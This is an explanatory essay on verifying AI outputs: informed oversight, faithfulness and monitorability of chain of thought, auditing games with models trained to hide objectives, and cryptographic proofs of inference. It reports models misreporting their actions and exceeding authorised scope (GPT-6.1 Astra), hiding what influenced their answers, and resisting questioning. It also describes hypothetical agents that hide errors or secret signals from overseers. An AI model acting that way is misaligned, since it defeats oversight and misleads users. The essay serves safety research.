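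All of that can happen without a hidden objective, but one would make it worse. Suppose a safety assessment depends on 50 results, and reviewers catch 95% of errors on average but only 40% of errors in statistics. An agent trying to make the assessment wrong would put its error in the statistics. The fund or laboratory relying on the assessment should therefore worry more about the weakest check than about the average catch rate.

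The reply also requires that people not rely on unchecked advice, which is a hard rule to keep. A programmer may test every program a model writes and still ask it which of 200 files most needs a careful review. If the model directs her away from the file with the flaw, she will still think she has followed the rule. She may also rely on the model's account of what it did, especially if it worked for hours while she wasn't watching.

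### OpenAI's decision on GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which was due for release in October 2026, partly because the model's accounts of what it had done were unreliable. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that internal tests showed more deceptive behaviour than in its predecessor, and that in some of them the model did not accurately disclose what it had done. It also tended to go beyond its authorised tasks without checking back. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation".

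Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests* reports that the model had become better at complex tasks and less likely to stop before finishing them, so a benchmark that counted only finished tasks would have favoured it. OpenAI based its decision to halt the launch on how the model behaved during the tasks and what it told users afterwards.

The press accounts give no error rates or transcripts, so it is hard to say what caused the false reports. The model may have had a hidden objective, it may have summarised carelessly, or its training may have rewarded reports that sounded successful. In each case, the user can't rely on the report and has to look at a record of what the model did.

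Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* says that OpenAI will keep the underlying base model, look for the root cause and use reinforcement learning to reward the correct behaviour. Such training might produce a model that always reports honestly, or one that does so only when a grader can compare its report with a record. More tests of the same kind would not distinguish between the two.

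### Informed oversight

Some outputs are hard to check because their quality depends on something only their maker can know. Paul Christiano named this problem informed oversight. *Informed oversight*, an article in Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment, describes an overseer B who wants an agent A to do well according to B's utility function U. The agent produces an output y and receives a reward B(y), the overseer's estimate of U(y). If that estimate is as good as any the agent could make, the agent can do no better than to pursue U. But even an overseer smarter than the agent may fail to make such an estimate, because the agent may have had thoughts while choosing y that the overseer never had.

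Suppose a Sudoku grid has so few starting digits that it has many solutions. An agent has to fill in some of the empty cells so that the grid can still be completed. It solves the whole puzzle and submits part of its solution. The overseer can solve the puzzle too, but her solution will probably differ from the agent's, so she can't use it to tell whether the agent's part can be completed. The agent can show the rest of its grid as a certificate, and the overseer can then check the rows, columns and boxes. The agent has an incentive to show the rest because doing so raises its reward.

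Christiano's example was an agent meant to produce original art. *Improbable Oversight, An Attempt at Informed Oversight* gives another version, in which the agent must write an original critical analysis using material from a library, without plagiarising it. Two painters could produce identical pictures, one by copying an existing picture and the other without having seen it. A checker that looks only at the picture cannot accept one and reject the other, because they differ only in how they were made. The earlier work is often a short proof of plagiarism, but to prove originality, the agent would have to show that no earlier work was the source. If it used a search tool, a log would record what it opened. Christiano points out that checking for copying is much harder when the agent has memorised the earlier work in its weights.

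Arbital's other examples use a one-way function O, such as the hash function SHA-256, which is easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. In one task, a string y is good if it equals O(111x) for some x, where 111x is x with three 1s in front. The overseer can't tell whether y is good by looking at it, but the agent can prove that it is by revealing x.

In the opposite task, y is good if it does not equal O(111x) for any short x, where "short" means 100 bits. An honest agent can toss 256 coins and record the results. At most 2¹⁰⁰ of the 2²⁵⁶ possible strings are bad, so its string is bad with probability at most 2⁻¹⁵⁶, or about 1 in 10⁴⁷. The agent can be practically certain that its string is good because it knows the string came from coin tosses. A dishonest agent picks a secret x and outputs O(111x), perhaps as a signal to an accomplice who also has x. Both strings look like random bits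 to the overseer, and testing every x at a trillion per second would take her about 40 billion years.

Asking for a further certificate doesn't help her. The agent claims that no suitable x exists, which an example could refute but not prove, whereas in the Sudoku case it claims that a completion exists, so one example is enough. Nobody knows a short proof of the claim that no suitable x exists for a function like SHA-256. The honest agent could give her a record of its coin tosses, but that would just be the string again, and the dishonest agent could supply one just as easily.

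The overseer can solve this particular problem by tossing 256 coins of her own and flipping the agent's bits wherever she gets heads. The result is uniformly random whatever the agent sent, so it is almost certainly good. Arbital warns that this method doesn't seem to extend to very different tasks, such as producing a picture of a cat that contains no secret message. Flipping random bits throughout the file would destroy the picture, while flipping only the least visible ones would not remove a message encoded in the cat's pose.

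A comment on Arbital's article also distinguishes examples where the agent can justify a good answer from examples where a short proof can show only that an answer is bad. It adds that realistic cases will have many arguments on both sides. The agent will volunteer the favourable ones, so the overseer needs a way to get the unfavourable ones from it.

### Rewarding explanations

Christiano raised the possibility of training an agent to explain each action it chooses, and rewarding it with the overseer's evaluation plus a bonus for how informative the explanation is. Saunders objects in *Informed Oversight through Generalizing Explanations* that this goes wrong whenever a good explanation would lower the evaluation.

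Suppose the overseer gives an original essay 6 points, and a plagiarised one 9 points if she doesn't know it is plagiarised and 2 if she does. She adds a bonus of 1 point for explaining an original essay and b points for revealing plagiarism. The agent then gets 7 points for an original essay, 9 for hidden plagiarism and 2 + b for plagiarism it reveals. It does best to plagiarise and keep quiet if b is less than 7, and to plagiarise and confess if b is more than 7. No value of b makes the original essay its best choice. The comment on Arbital's article raises a similar worry, that an agent rewarded for information will choose its actions to be rich in information.

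Saunders proposes that the overseer evaluate each action after reading all earlier explanations but before reading the explanation for that action, and give a bonus only for new information. The first time the agent plagiarises and explains how, it receives 9 points plus the bonus b. After that, the overseer recognises the trick, so the same kind of plagiarism earns 2 points and no bonus, less than the 6 or more points for an original essay. Each action is a separate episode, so the agent gains nothing by withholding an explanation to protect later rewards.

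The overseer still suffers one bad action of each kind. That may be acceptable for essays in training, but not for an action that does serious damage the first time. Saunders also notes that training is harder when each kind of explanation earns a reward only once, and that an agent may be able to carry out a deceptive strategy well before it can explain the strategy. In the meantime, the overseer can't detect that anything is wrong.

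The scheme also fails if the explanation does not generalise to other actions of the same kind. The one-way function task is an extreme case. If the agent reveals the x behind one bad string, the overseer learns to reject that string, but the agent can still choose from about 10³⁰ other values of x.

### Whether models disclose what influenced them

Many models already write out a chain of thought, so an overseer could read that instead of requesting separate explanations. Claude 3.5 Haiku's false account of how it added 36 and 59 is only one example. To measure how often models disclose what influenced their answers, Yanda Chen and colleagues (2025) added hints to multiple-choice questions and looked at cases where a hint changed the model's answer. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. Models that learned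 through reinforcement learning to exploit hints for reward mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

Young ran a similar test on 12 open-weight models. Each model answered 498 questions without a hint and then with various hints, all pointing to the same wrong answer. One hint said a Stanford professor favoured that answer, and another presented it as coming from an answer key obtained without authorisation. Young counted a hint as influential if the model switched to the hinted answer. Claude Sonnet 4 then judged whether the model's reasoning acknowledged relying on the hint. As a second measure, Young searched the reasoning for keywords and gave the unclear cases to a panel of three other models.

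| Model | Acknowledged the hint (Claude Sonnet 4) | Acknowledged the hint (keywords and panel) | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 89.9% | 97.6% | +7.7 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 84.9% | 94.7% | +9.8 |
| OLMo-3.1-32B-Think | 81.0% | 71.9% | −9.1 |
| Step-3.5-Flash | 75.3% | 96.0% | +20.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 74.8% | 94.8% | +20.0 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 73.1% | 91.2% | +18.1 |
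| Qwen3.5-27B | 68.3% | 98.9% | +30.6 |
| ERNIE-4.5-21B | 62.8% | 75.1% | +12.3 |
| Nemotron-Nano-9B | 60.9% | 67.4% | +6.5 |
| OLMo-3-7B-Think | 56.9% | 80.2% | +23.3 |
| QwQ-32B | 56.3% | 66.5% | +10.2 |
| Seed-1.6-Flash | 39.7% | 37.1% | −2.6 |

The models acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of 10,276 cases by the first measure and 82.6% by the second. The choice of measure matters a great deal for some models, such as Qwen3.5-27B, which ranks first on one and seventh on the other. DeepSeek-R1's 74.8% is nearly twice the 2025 figure. Young attributes the difference to more explicit hints, possible changes to the model and a broader standard for acknowledgement. So these percentages are useful for comparing models within one test, but they don't give the general probability that a model's reasoning is honest. Some of the switches may also have been unrelated to the hint, in which case a model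 that didn't mention it would wrongly count as unfaithful.

The models were least likely to acknowledge influences that seem innocent. They acknowledged the unauthorised answer key 79.4% of the time, the professor's opinion 53.9%, and a claim about their own earlier answer 35.5%. Young cites an experiment by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged harmful hints 94.6% of the time and helpful ones less than 2% of the time.

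A keyword search found mentions of the hint in about 87.5% of the models' reasoning but only 28.6% of their final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B the figures were 93.0% and zero. Young takes this as a sign that models systematically suppress the information. A simpler explanation is that the prompt required them to select an answer, not to list their influences. Either way, a user who sees only the final answer misses the information.

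Planted hints are artificial, but *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found unfaithful reasoning on ordinary questions too. One sign is that a model gives the same yes-or-no answer to two contradictory questions and justifies each answer with different reasoning. Models trained to reason at length were more faithful, but not entirely.

In Young's test, the hinted answers were wrong, so a sound checker would have rejected them and the missing acknowledgement would have done no harm. The acknowledgement helps predict how a model will answer questions that nobody can check. For example, someone who wants an independent opinion on a medical treatment would want to know that the model tends to adopt the view of any professor mentioned in the question.

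### The value of reasoning traces and how easily it could be lost

A chain of thought can help to catch misbehaviour even if it leaves things out. Researchers call a model monitorable if someone reading its reasoning can tell when it is misbehaving. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), by researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organisations, gives two reasons why current models are often monitorable.

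Hard tasks force models to write down some of their reasoning. In a transformer, the type of network behind nearly all leading models, information passes through a fixed series of layers each time the model produces a piece of text. A result from a late layer can get back to an early one only if the model writes it out and reads it again, so a long enough chain of dependent steps has to pass through the text. Models also tend to reason in writing even when they don't need to. Models that were cheating or sabotaging a task have often written things like "Let's hack".

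Neither reason guarantees that the incriminating part will be readable. A model might use words in ways people can't decode, or write down only the harmless part of its reasoning. An overseer therefore learns much more from finding a written plan to cheat than from finding none, and Korbak and colleagues warn against taking a clean chain of thought as strong evidence of safety when the model could have done the bad reasoning internally.

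They also think monitorability may be fragile. Models might drift away from readable English with more training on results alone. Rewarding reasoning for looking good is another threat, and even rewarding the final answer can affect the reasoning, because the same weights produce both. New designs might let models reason in internal numbers without writing anything. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) adds that rewards that don't match what developers want can make a model harder to monitor. In September 2026, OpenAI said monitorability had decreased in GPT-6 Astra.

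Korbak and colleagues want developers to measure monitorability, publish the results and take them into account when deciding which models to train and release. If monitorability deteriorates during training, a developer might go back to an earlier version of the model. But they don't want developers to preserve it in every case. Training a model's reasoning directly might make the model considerably safer, which could justify some loss of monitorability.

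*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) proposes measuring legibility and coverage. Coverage is whether the text contains all the reasoning a person would need to reach the same answer. The paper advises against using these measures as a training objective, because a model could learn to score well without being any easier to monitor. It also says the measures don't account for strategic behaviour. For example, the contestant who made up his working for 8051 would get full marks on both.

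### Auditing games

Researchers can also examine a model's internal activity and training data. To test how well this works, they need models whose hidden objectives they already know. In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained such a model and had four teams of people investigate it.

The model's objective was to exploit flaws in reward models, which are programs that score a language model's responses during training. It had read made-up documents describing about fifty such flaws, including a preference for chocolate in recipes. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, trained Llama 3.3 70B Instruct in a similar way. Their model put unnecessary decimals in numbers and added film recommendations. It also exploited flaws that it had read about but never practised exploiting, which suggests it had learned a general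 objective rather than specific habits. According to the documents, reward models gave very low scores to responses that admitted to being influenced by these flaws, so pursuing the objective included hiding it.

A user who checked this model's facts might find no errors. For example, an explanation of photosynthesis can be correct and still end by recommending two documentaries the user didn't ask for.

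The replicated model would explain its objective under questioning until its final stage of training, which taught it to resist questioning. After that, it almost never did. Marks and colleagues had got information out of the original model by having it continue a text about "the assistant", which worked in 11.4% of samples, but this method failed on the replication. Sheshadri and colleagues then used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates a network's internal activity into features. They found a feature that was active both when the model exploited a flaw and when it read the documents about flaws. In the original Llama model, the same feature responded mostly to technical and scientific text, so its usual meaning would not have revealed the objective. They don't know whether the feature would have helped an auditor who didn't know what to look for.

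People can play an auditing game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* therefore had AI agents investigate the original model, using conversation, interpretability tools and a search of the training data. A single agent found the hidden objective 13% of the time, and often failed because it fixated on an early guess. Running many agents and combining their findings raised the success rate to 42%. The interpretability tools and the training-data search were key to finding the objective. The researchers had used this game while developing the agents, so success rates may be lower on other models.

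The newest results are less favourable to inspecting models' internals. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or secret loyalty to a country. They implanted each behaviour in two ways and used two methods to train the models not to confess. An AI investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned each model using different tools and made ten guesses. It succeeded if any guess was right.

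The investigator succeeded 35.5% of the time with ordinary conversation alone. The best tool raised this to 58.0% without access to the target's internals, by having a second model write many varied openings of texts for the target to continue. Tools that read or altered the target's internal activity did worse. They raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest group of models, but made little difference on models that had learned their behaviour from example conversations. One of these tools, which pushed the target's internal activity towards honesty, cut the overall success rate to 22.3%.

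A model's internals may still contain useful evidence despite these results. Sheshadri and colleagues found that the investigator sometimes underused a tool that produced relevant evidence, or couldn't separate that evidence from noise. A more capable investigator might do better with the same tools. Unlike Anthropic's earlier agents, the investigator in this study also had no tool for searching the training data.

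Developers who audit a real model don't know whether it has a hidden objective. In AuditBench, however, every model had a hidden behaviour and the investigator always made ten guesses, so the success rates don't measure how often the same method would wrongly accuse a model without one. If it did so often, its accusations would be poor evidence. Developers could require stronger evidence before accepting an accusation, but they would then miss more of the models that do have hidden objectives.

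## Certificates that do show how a computation was done

Auditors can question a model or inspect its internals and still miss a hidden objective. A certificate showing how the model found its answer would be stronger evidence, if one were possible. Cryptographers can already certify that someone probably did a lot of computation, that the prover has a solution, or that a particular program gives a particular output. Interpretability researchers have gone further and based proofs on how a network works inside, but so far only for tiny networks.

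### Effort

In a proof of work, the checker chooses a fresh string, and the prover must find a number that, when appended to the string, gives a hash beginning with k zero bits. For a good hash function, nobody knows a faster method than trying one number after another. Each try succeeds with probability 2⁻ᵏ, so the search takes about 2ᵏ tries on average. With k = 40, that is about a trillion tries, while the checker needs only one hash to confirm the result.

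A proof of work is evidence of effort only on average. About one prover in ten will succeed within a tenth of the expected number of tries. The winning number looks the same whether it came from one fast chip or a million laptops. A proof of work also can't show that a model thought hard about a medical question, because the effort goes into computing hashes.

### Possession of a solution

A proof of knowledge shows that the prover has a solution, not just that one exists. The definition uses an extractor, a program that can run the prover, rewind it to an earlier point and run it again with different messages. A protocol is a proof of knowledge for a relation R(x, w) if the extractor can efficiently get a w that satisfies R(x, w) from any prover that convinces the checker about x with more than a small probability. *Proof of All* (Barbara, 2019) presents this as an alternative definition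 of soundness.

A protocol by Claus Schnorr shows how extraction works. Suppose the prover claims to know an x for which 2ˣ = 13 modulo 23. The powers of 2 modulo 23 repeat every 11 steps, so exponents can be reduced modulo 11.

1. The prover picks a random r, say 4, and sends 2⁴ = 16.
2. The checker sends a random challenge c between 0 and 10, say 3.
3. The prover replies with s = r + cx modulo 11, which here is 3.
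4. The checker accepts if 2ˢ = 16 × 13ᶜ modulo 23. Both sides are 8, so it accepts.

The extractor now rewinds the prover to just after it sent 16 and gives it the challenge 5. The prover replies with 6. The two replies differ by 3 and the challenges by 2, so 2x = 3 modulo 11, which gives x = 7. A real checker can't rewind the prover, so it doesn't learn x this way.

The extractor would get the same 7 from a prover that tried every exponent, one that stole the number from someone's computer, or one that picked 7 first and calculated 13 from it. The proof shows that the prover has the solution, but not how the prover got it.

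### Running a stated program

In verifiable computation, the user specifies a program f and an input x, and the prover returns an output y with a proof that y = f(x). Checking the proof should take much less effort than running f. Woodcock, Andersen and colleagues (2022), in *State of the Art Report*, point out that the checker does not compare f with any specification. If a bug in f makes f(x) wrong, an honest prover will return the wrong answer with a valid proof.

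A certificate for the result can catch such a bug. Suppose f is supposed to multiply two n × n matrices A and B, and it outputs C. Rūsiņš Freivalds's method picks a random vector v of zeros and ones and compares A(Bv) with Cv. This takes about 3n² multiplications, compared with n³ for the schoolbook product, and each run catches a wrong C at least half the time. Dumas (2018), in *Proof-of-work certificates that can be efficiently computed in the cloud*, compares the two approaches for n = 2,048. With Freivalds's check, the server took 0.65 seconds and the client 0.01. With a general-purpose proof of the computation, they took 18.23 and 2.89 seconds. (Dumas calls certificates like Freivalds's "proof-of-work certificates", but they have nothing to do with hash puzzles.)

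Most of what a language model writes has no such certificate, so researchers try to prove that a specified model wrote it. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) expresses this claim as y = F(W, x, r), where y is the text, W is the model's weights, x is the prompt, and r is a random seed that the company running the model did not choose.

The company first commits to W. It can do this by hashing the weights in blocks, then hashing the hashes together until one short string is left. Changing any weight would change the string. After running the model, the company commits to the intermediate values in a similar way.

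The prover then has to show that each step follows from the one before. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) describes the usual methods. Each entry in a matrix product is a sum, so the prover can use the sumcheck protocol from the counting example. For functions that are awkward to write as sums and products, the prover shows that every input–output pair it used appears in a table of correct pairs. Some systems prove the whole model together, while *NanoZK* (2026) produces a separate proof for each layer so that many computers can work in parallel.

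The arithmetic has to be exact, but language models normally use rounded decimals. The rounding depends on the order of the additions, so the same prompt can give different text on different hardware, and one changed word affects everything after it. Solberg therefore converts each model to an integer version in which the inputs determine every rounding and every random choice of word. The proof also works modulo a prime near 2³¹, so every sum must stay small enough not to wrap around. Modulo 101, for example, 60 + 50 and 9 are the same number, and a prover could substitute one for the other.

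The integer version differs slightly from the original model. For Qwen2.5-32B, an open model with 32.5 billion weights, both versions gave the same most likely next token (a word or part of a word) at 86.3% of positions in Wikipedia text. On two newer models, the integer versions scored within 1.7 percentage points of the originals on two benchmarks. Song (2026), in *FlashProve-Next*, objects that companies don't serve these integer models, so the proofs describe a substitute for the model that customers use. This objection doesn't apply if the company agrees to serve the integer version.

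### The cost of proving a model's output

In late 2025 these proofs still looked impractical. *DiFR* (2025) cites a method that took about 2,646 seconds per token for a model with 7 billion weights. It also repeats an estimate that another system, zkLLM, would take 18 days to prove a 2,000-token reply from a model with 13 billion weights. That estimate assumed a separate proof for every token, but newer systems can prove a whole sequence at once.

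Solberg compares three systems, each running on a single graphics processor. FlashProve is Anthropic's system, and Sable is Solberg's own. Some of the models use only part of their weights for each token.

| System and model | Weights used per token | Tokens | Proving time | Picoseconds per weight and token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM, Llama 2 | 13.0 billion | 2,048 | 803 s | 30.2 |
| FlashProve, Llama 4 Maverick | 16.2 billion of 400.7 billion | 24 × 1,024 | 223 s | 0.56 |
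| Sable, Qwen2.5-32B | 32.5 billion | 4,096 | 92.5 s | 0.69 |
| Sable, Qwen2.5-32B | 32.5 billion | 16,384 | 397.5 s | 0.75 |
| Sable, Qwen3-30B-A3B | 3.3 billion of 30.5 billion | 4,096 | 84.7 s | 6.27 |

The systems ran on different processors and prove different claims. By default, a FlashProve proof checks only the one token that follows a 1,024-token text. A Sable proof covers every token of the reply and the rule for when to stop, although the replies in these tests were only 16 tokens long and followed very long prompts. FlashProve and zkLLM proofs are also zero-knowledge, meaning they reveal nothing beyond the truth of the claim. Sable's proofs are not, and Solberg estimates that about 20,000 of them would be enough to leak a secret set of weights. So Sable is currently suitable mainly for open models.

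Producing a Sable proof for Qwen2.5-32B takes 41 to 50 times as long as computing the same tokens with the integer model, and about 90 times as long as computing them with a fast engine for the ordinary model. A proof for 4,096 tokens costs 6.4 cents of processor time, takes up 134.8 MiB and can be checked in 19 seconds on one CPU core. Song puts FlashProve's proving time at 71 to 93 times what a fast deployment takes to process the prompt. Users could accept this overhead for an occasional important answer, but it would be a lot to add to every conversation.

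Checking a random sample of the computation is much faster than proving all of it. On a model with 7 billion weights, *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports committing to all the intermediate values in 5.8 milliseconds, while zkLLM took 388.3 seconds to prove the same model's output. The checker then examines only a few of those values. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) applies sampled proofs to a model with 70 billion weights, though only in a single run.

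Song's system also checks samples, and its default settings allow the company to get just under half of the computation wrong every time. If at least half is wrong, 105 random samples all miss the errors with probability at most 2⁻¹⁰⁵, so even 2⁶⁴ attempts have at most a 2⁻⁴¹ chance of success. This protects well against a company that secretly swaps in a cheaper model, which would make nearly all of the computation wrong. Someone changing one sentence of financial advice could stay well below the threshold, and Song explicitly excludes such small changes from the guarantee.

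### The purpose of the computation

In these proofs, the company that runs the model is the untrusted prover, and the model is part of the claim. Suppose the pension fund's model follows policy B and recommends investments that benefit its maker. An honest company can still give a valid proof that these exact weights produced this advice. The proof shows which weights ran, but not what the advice was meant to achieve. Song's list of things the system doesn't protect against includes a model that strategically shortens its own chain of thought.

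The intermediate values don't settle the question either, even if the company reveals them. Solberg's proof for 16,384 tokens involves about 600 billion of them, and reading them at one per second would take about 19,000 years.

The proof doesn't show that the company got the answer by running the model. Song says the claim is about having a valid record of the computation. A company that had already worked out 36 + 59 on a calculator could run the model afterwards and prove that it also gives 95. This rarely matters to the user, because the text is still what the model would have written.

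The proofs can connect an audit to the model people actually use. If auditors have studied a set of weights, a proof of inference can show a customer that the same weights produced her answer. Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *zkLLMPoT*, apply a similar idea to tests. The developer commits to the weights before the auditor chooses the test questions, so the developer can't tune the model to them. The developer then proves the model's score without revealing the weights.

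Liang and colleagues estimate that a proof for 512 tokens takes 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. These estimates add up separate measurements of the main operations on artificial data, so a complete proof may take longer. They also caution that such a certificate doesn't guarantee safety more broadly. A model that followed policy B could still earn an excellent score, and the developer would have a valid proof of that score.

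Hidden objectives usually come from training, so one might want to certify the training as well. According to Xia and colleagues, a proof for one step of a light form of fine-tuning takes two to four minutes on models with 3 to 13 billion weights, about a thousand times as long as the step itself. A proof for a whole training run would establish which data and algorithm the developer used. But Anthropic's test model got its hidden objective partly from training on documents, and someone would still have had to notice what the model would learn from them.

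### Proofs that use the mechanism

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tried to turn an understanding of a network's internals into a proof about its behaviour. They trained 151 small transformers to find the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63, and aimed to prove a lower bound on each network's accuracy over all 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) possible inputs.

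Researchers worked out how the networks did the task. Each network puts more attention on larger numbers, about 3.4 times as much for each increase of 1, and then copies the number it attends to most. Given 50 and 47, it puts about 40 times as much attention on the 50 as on the 47, so it outputs 50.

They then wrote 102 proof strategies that used this account to different degrees. Each strategy consists of a program that computes a number from a network's weights and a theorem that this number is never higher than the network's true accuracy. The theorem holds for every network of this design, regardless of how the network works. If the researchers' account of the mechanism is wrong, the bound is still valid, though it may be too low to be useful.

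The simplest strategy runs the network on every input. It requires no understanding of the network and gives the exact accuracy, 99.92% on average, but takes about 2⁴⁷ arithmetic operations. Another strategy uses the network's structure to reduce the number of cases to check. Roughly, if the network is right about every simpler input made from the largest number, the last number and at most one of the others, it is right about the original input too. This takes about 2²⁵ operations, 4 million times fewer, and proves an average accuracy of at least 95.31%.

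The shortest proofs use most of what the researchers knew about the mechanism. For example, they treat all numbers well below the maximum as one group and assume the worst case for it. These proofs take about 2²¹ operations, but the best of them prove only 70.2% on average, and some prove almost nothing.

A tight bound alone is not evidence of understanding, because trying every input also produces one. A tight bound with a short proof is better evidence. Gross and colleagues found that among proofs of similar length, bounds tended to be tighter for networks that matched the simplified account more closely. For the proof strategy with the clearest trend, this match explained about 41% of the variation in the bounds.

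The main obstacle for Gross and colleagues was what they call "structureless noise", the small errors left by the simplified account. A proof has to allow for these errors combining in the worst possible way. Suppose 100 leftover terms each add or subtract 1. If the signs are random, the total will typically be about 10 in either direction, but a proof that doesn't track the signs has to allow for 100. When they approximated several matrices separately instead of multiplying them out first, the bound on the combined error was orders of magnitude larger than the real error, which made the accuracy bound worthless. They suggest that future work might replace worst-case bounds with estimates of the typical case, but that would give up soundness.

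*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends compact proofs for judging whether an explanation of a network is accurate and simple, and lists Wu and colleagues (2024) and Jaburi and colleagues (2025) as later work on the method. Compact proofs remain the closest link between a sound certificate and an understanding of a network's internals, but the method is very far from working on today's largest models. Going by its dimensions, each network in the 2024 paper has 8,320 weights, while Llama 4 Maverick has about 48 million times as many. The paper's networks also have a single layer and lack components that large language models rely on.

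Besides size, another difficulty is that the method requires a formula that scores each output. Such a formula is easy to write for "the largest of four numbers" but not for "honest investment advice".

### Plans, hidden objectives and deceptive answers

Suppose the hospital gets its robot's plan from an outside company. A zero-knowledge proof could assure the user that the company has a valid plan without showing it to her, but then she would have no chance to notice the fire door.

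Verifiable computation can help more if she understands the program. If the company proves that the plan came from a standard search program that always returns the alphabetically first of the shortest plans, she knows that nobody picked it from the valid plans for some other purpose. If the program is a neural network, the proof also stops the company from choosing among the valid plans, because the weights, input and seed determine the output, but the weights might still favour fire doors.

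For the pension fund, a proof based on the mechanism would be the most valuable, because it would cover inputs that nobody checks. But the bound would have to be extremely tight, because policy B needs only one large investment, and a guarantee of at least 95.31% accuracy on the four-number task still allows errors on about 787,000 inputs. Until such proofs exist for large models, the fund can at best get a proof that it is using the weights that auditors examined.

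When an agent gives a false account of its work, as GPT-6.1 Astra did in OpenAI's tests, a proof of inference would confirm that the model wrote the account, but not that the account is true. The same kind of proof could cover the commands the agent issued, which the user could then compare with the agent's account. The user would still need a trustworthy record of what those commands did, because the proof doesn't cover the computers the agent was using.
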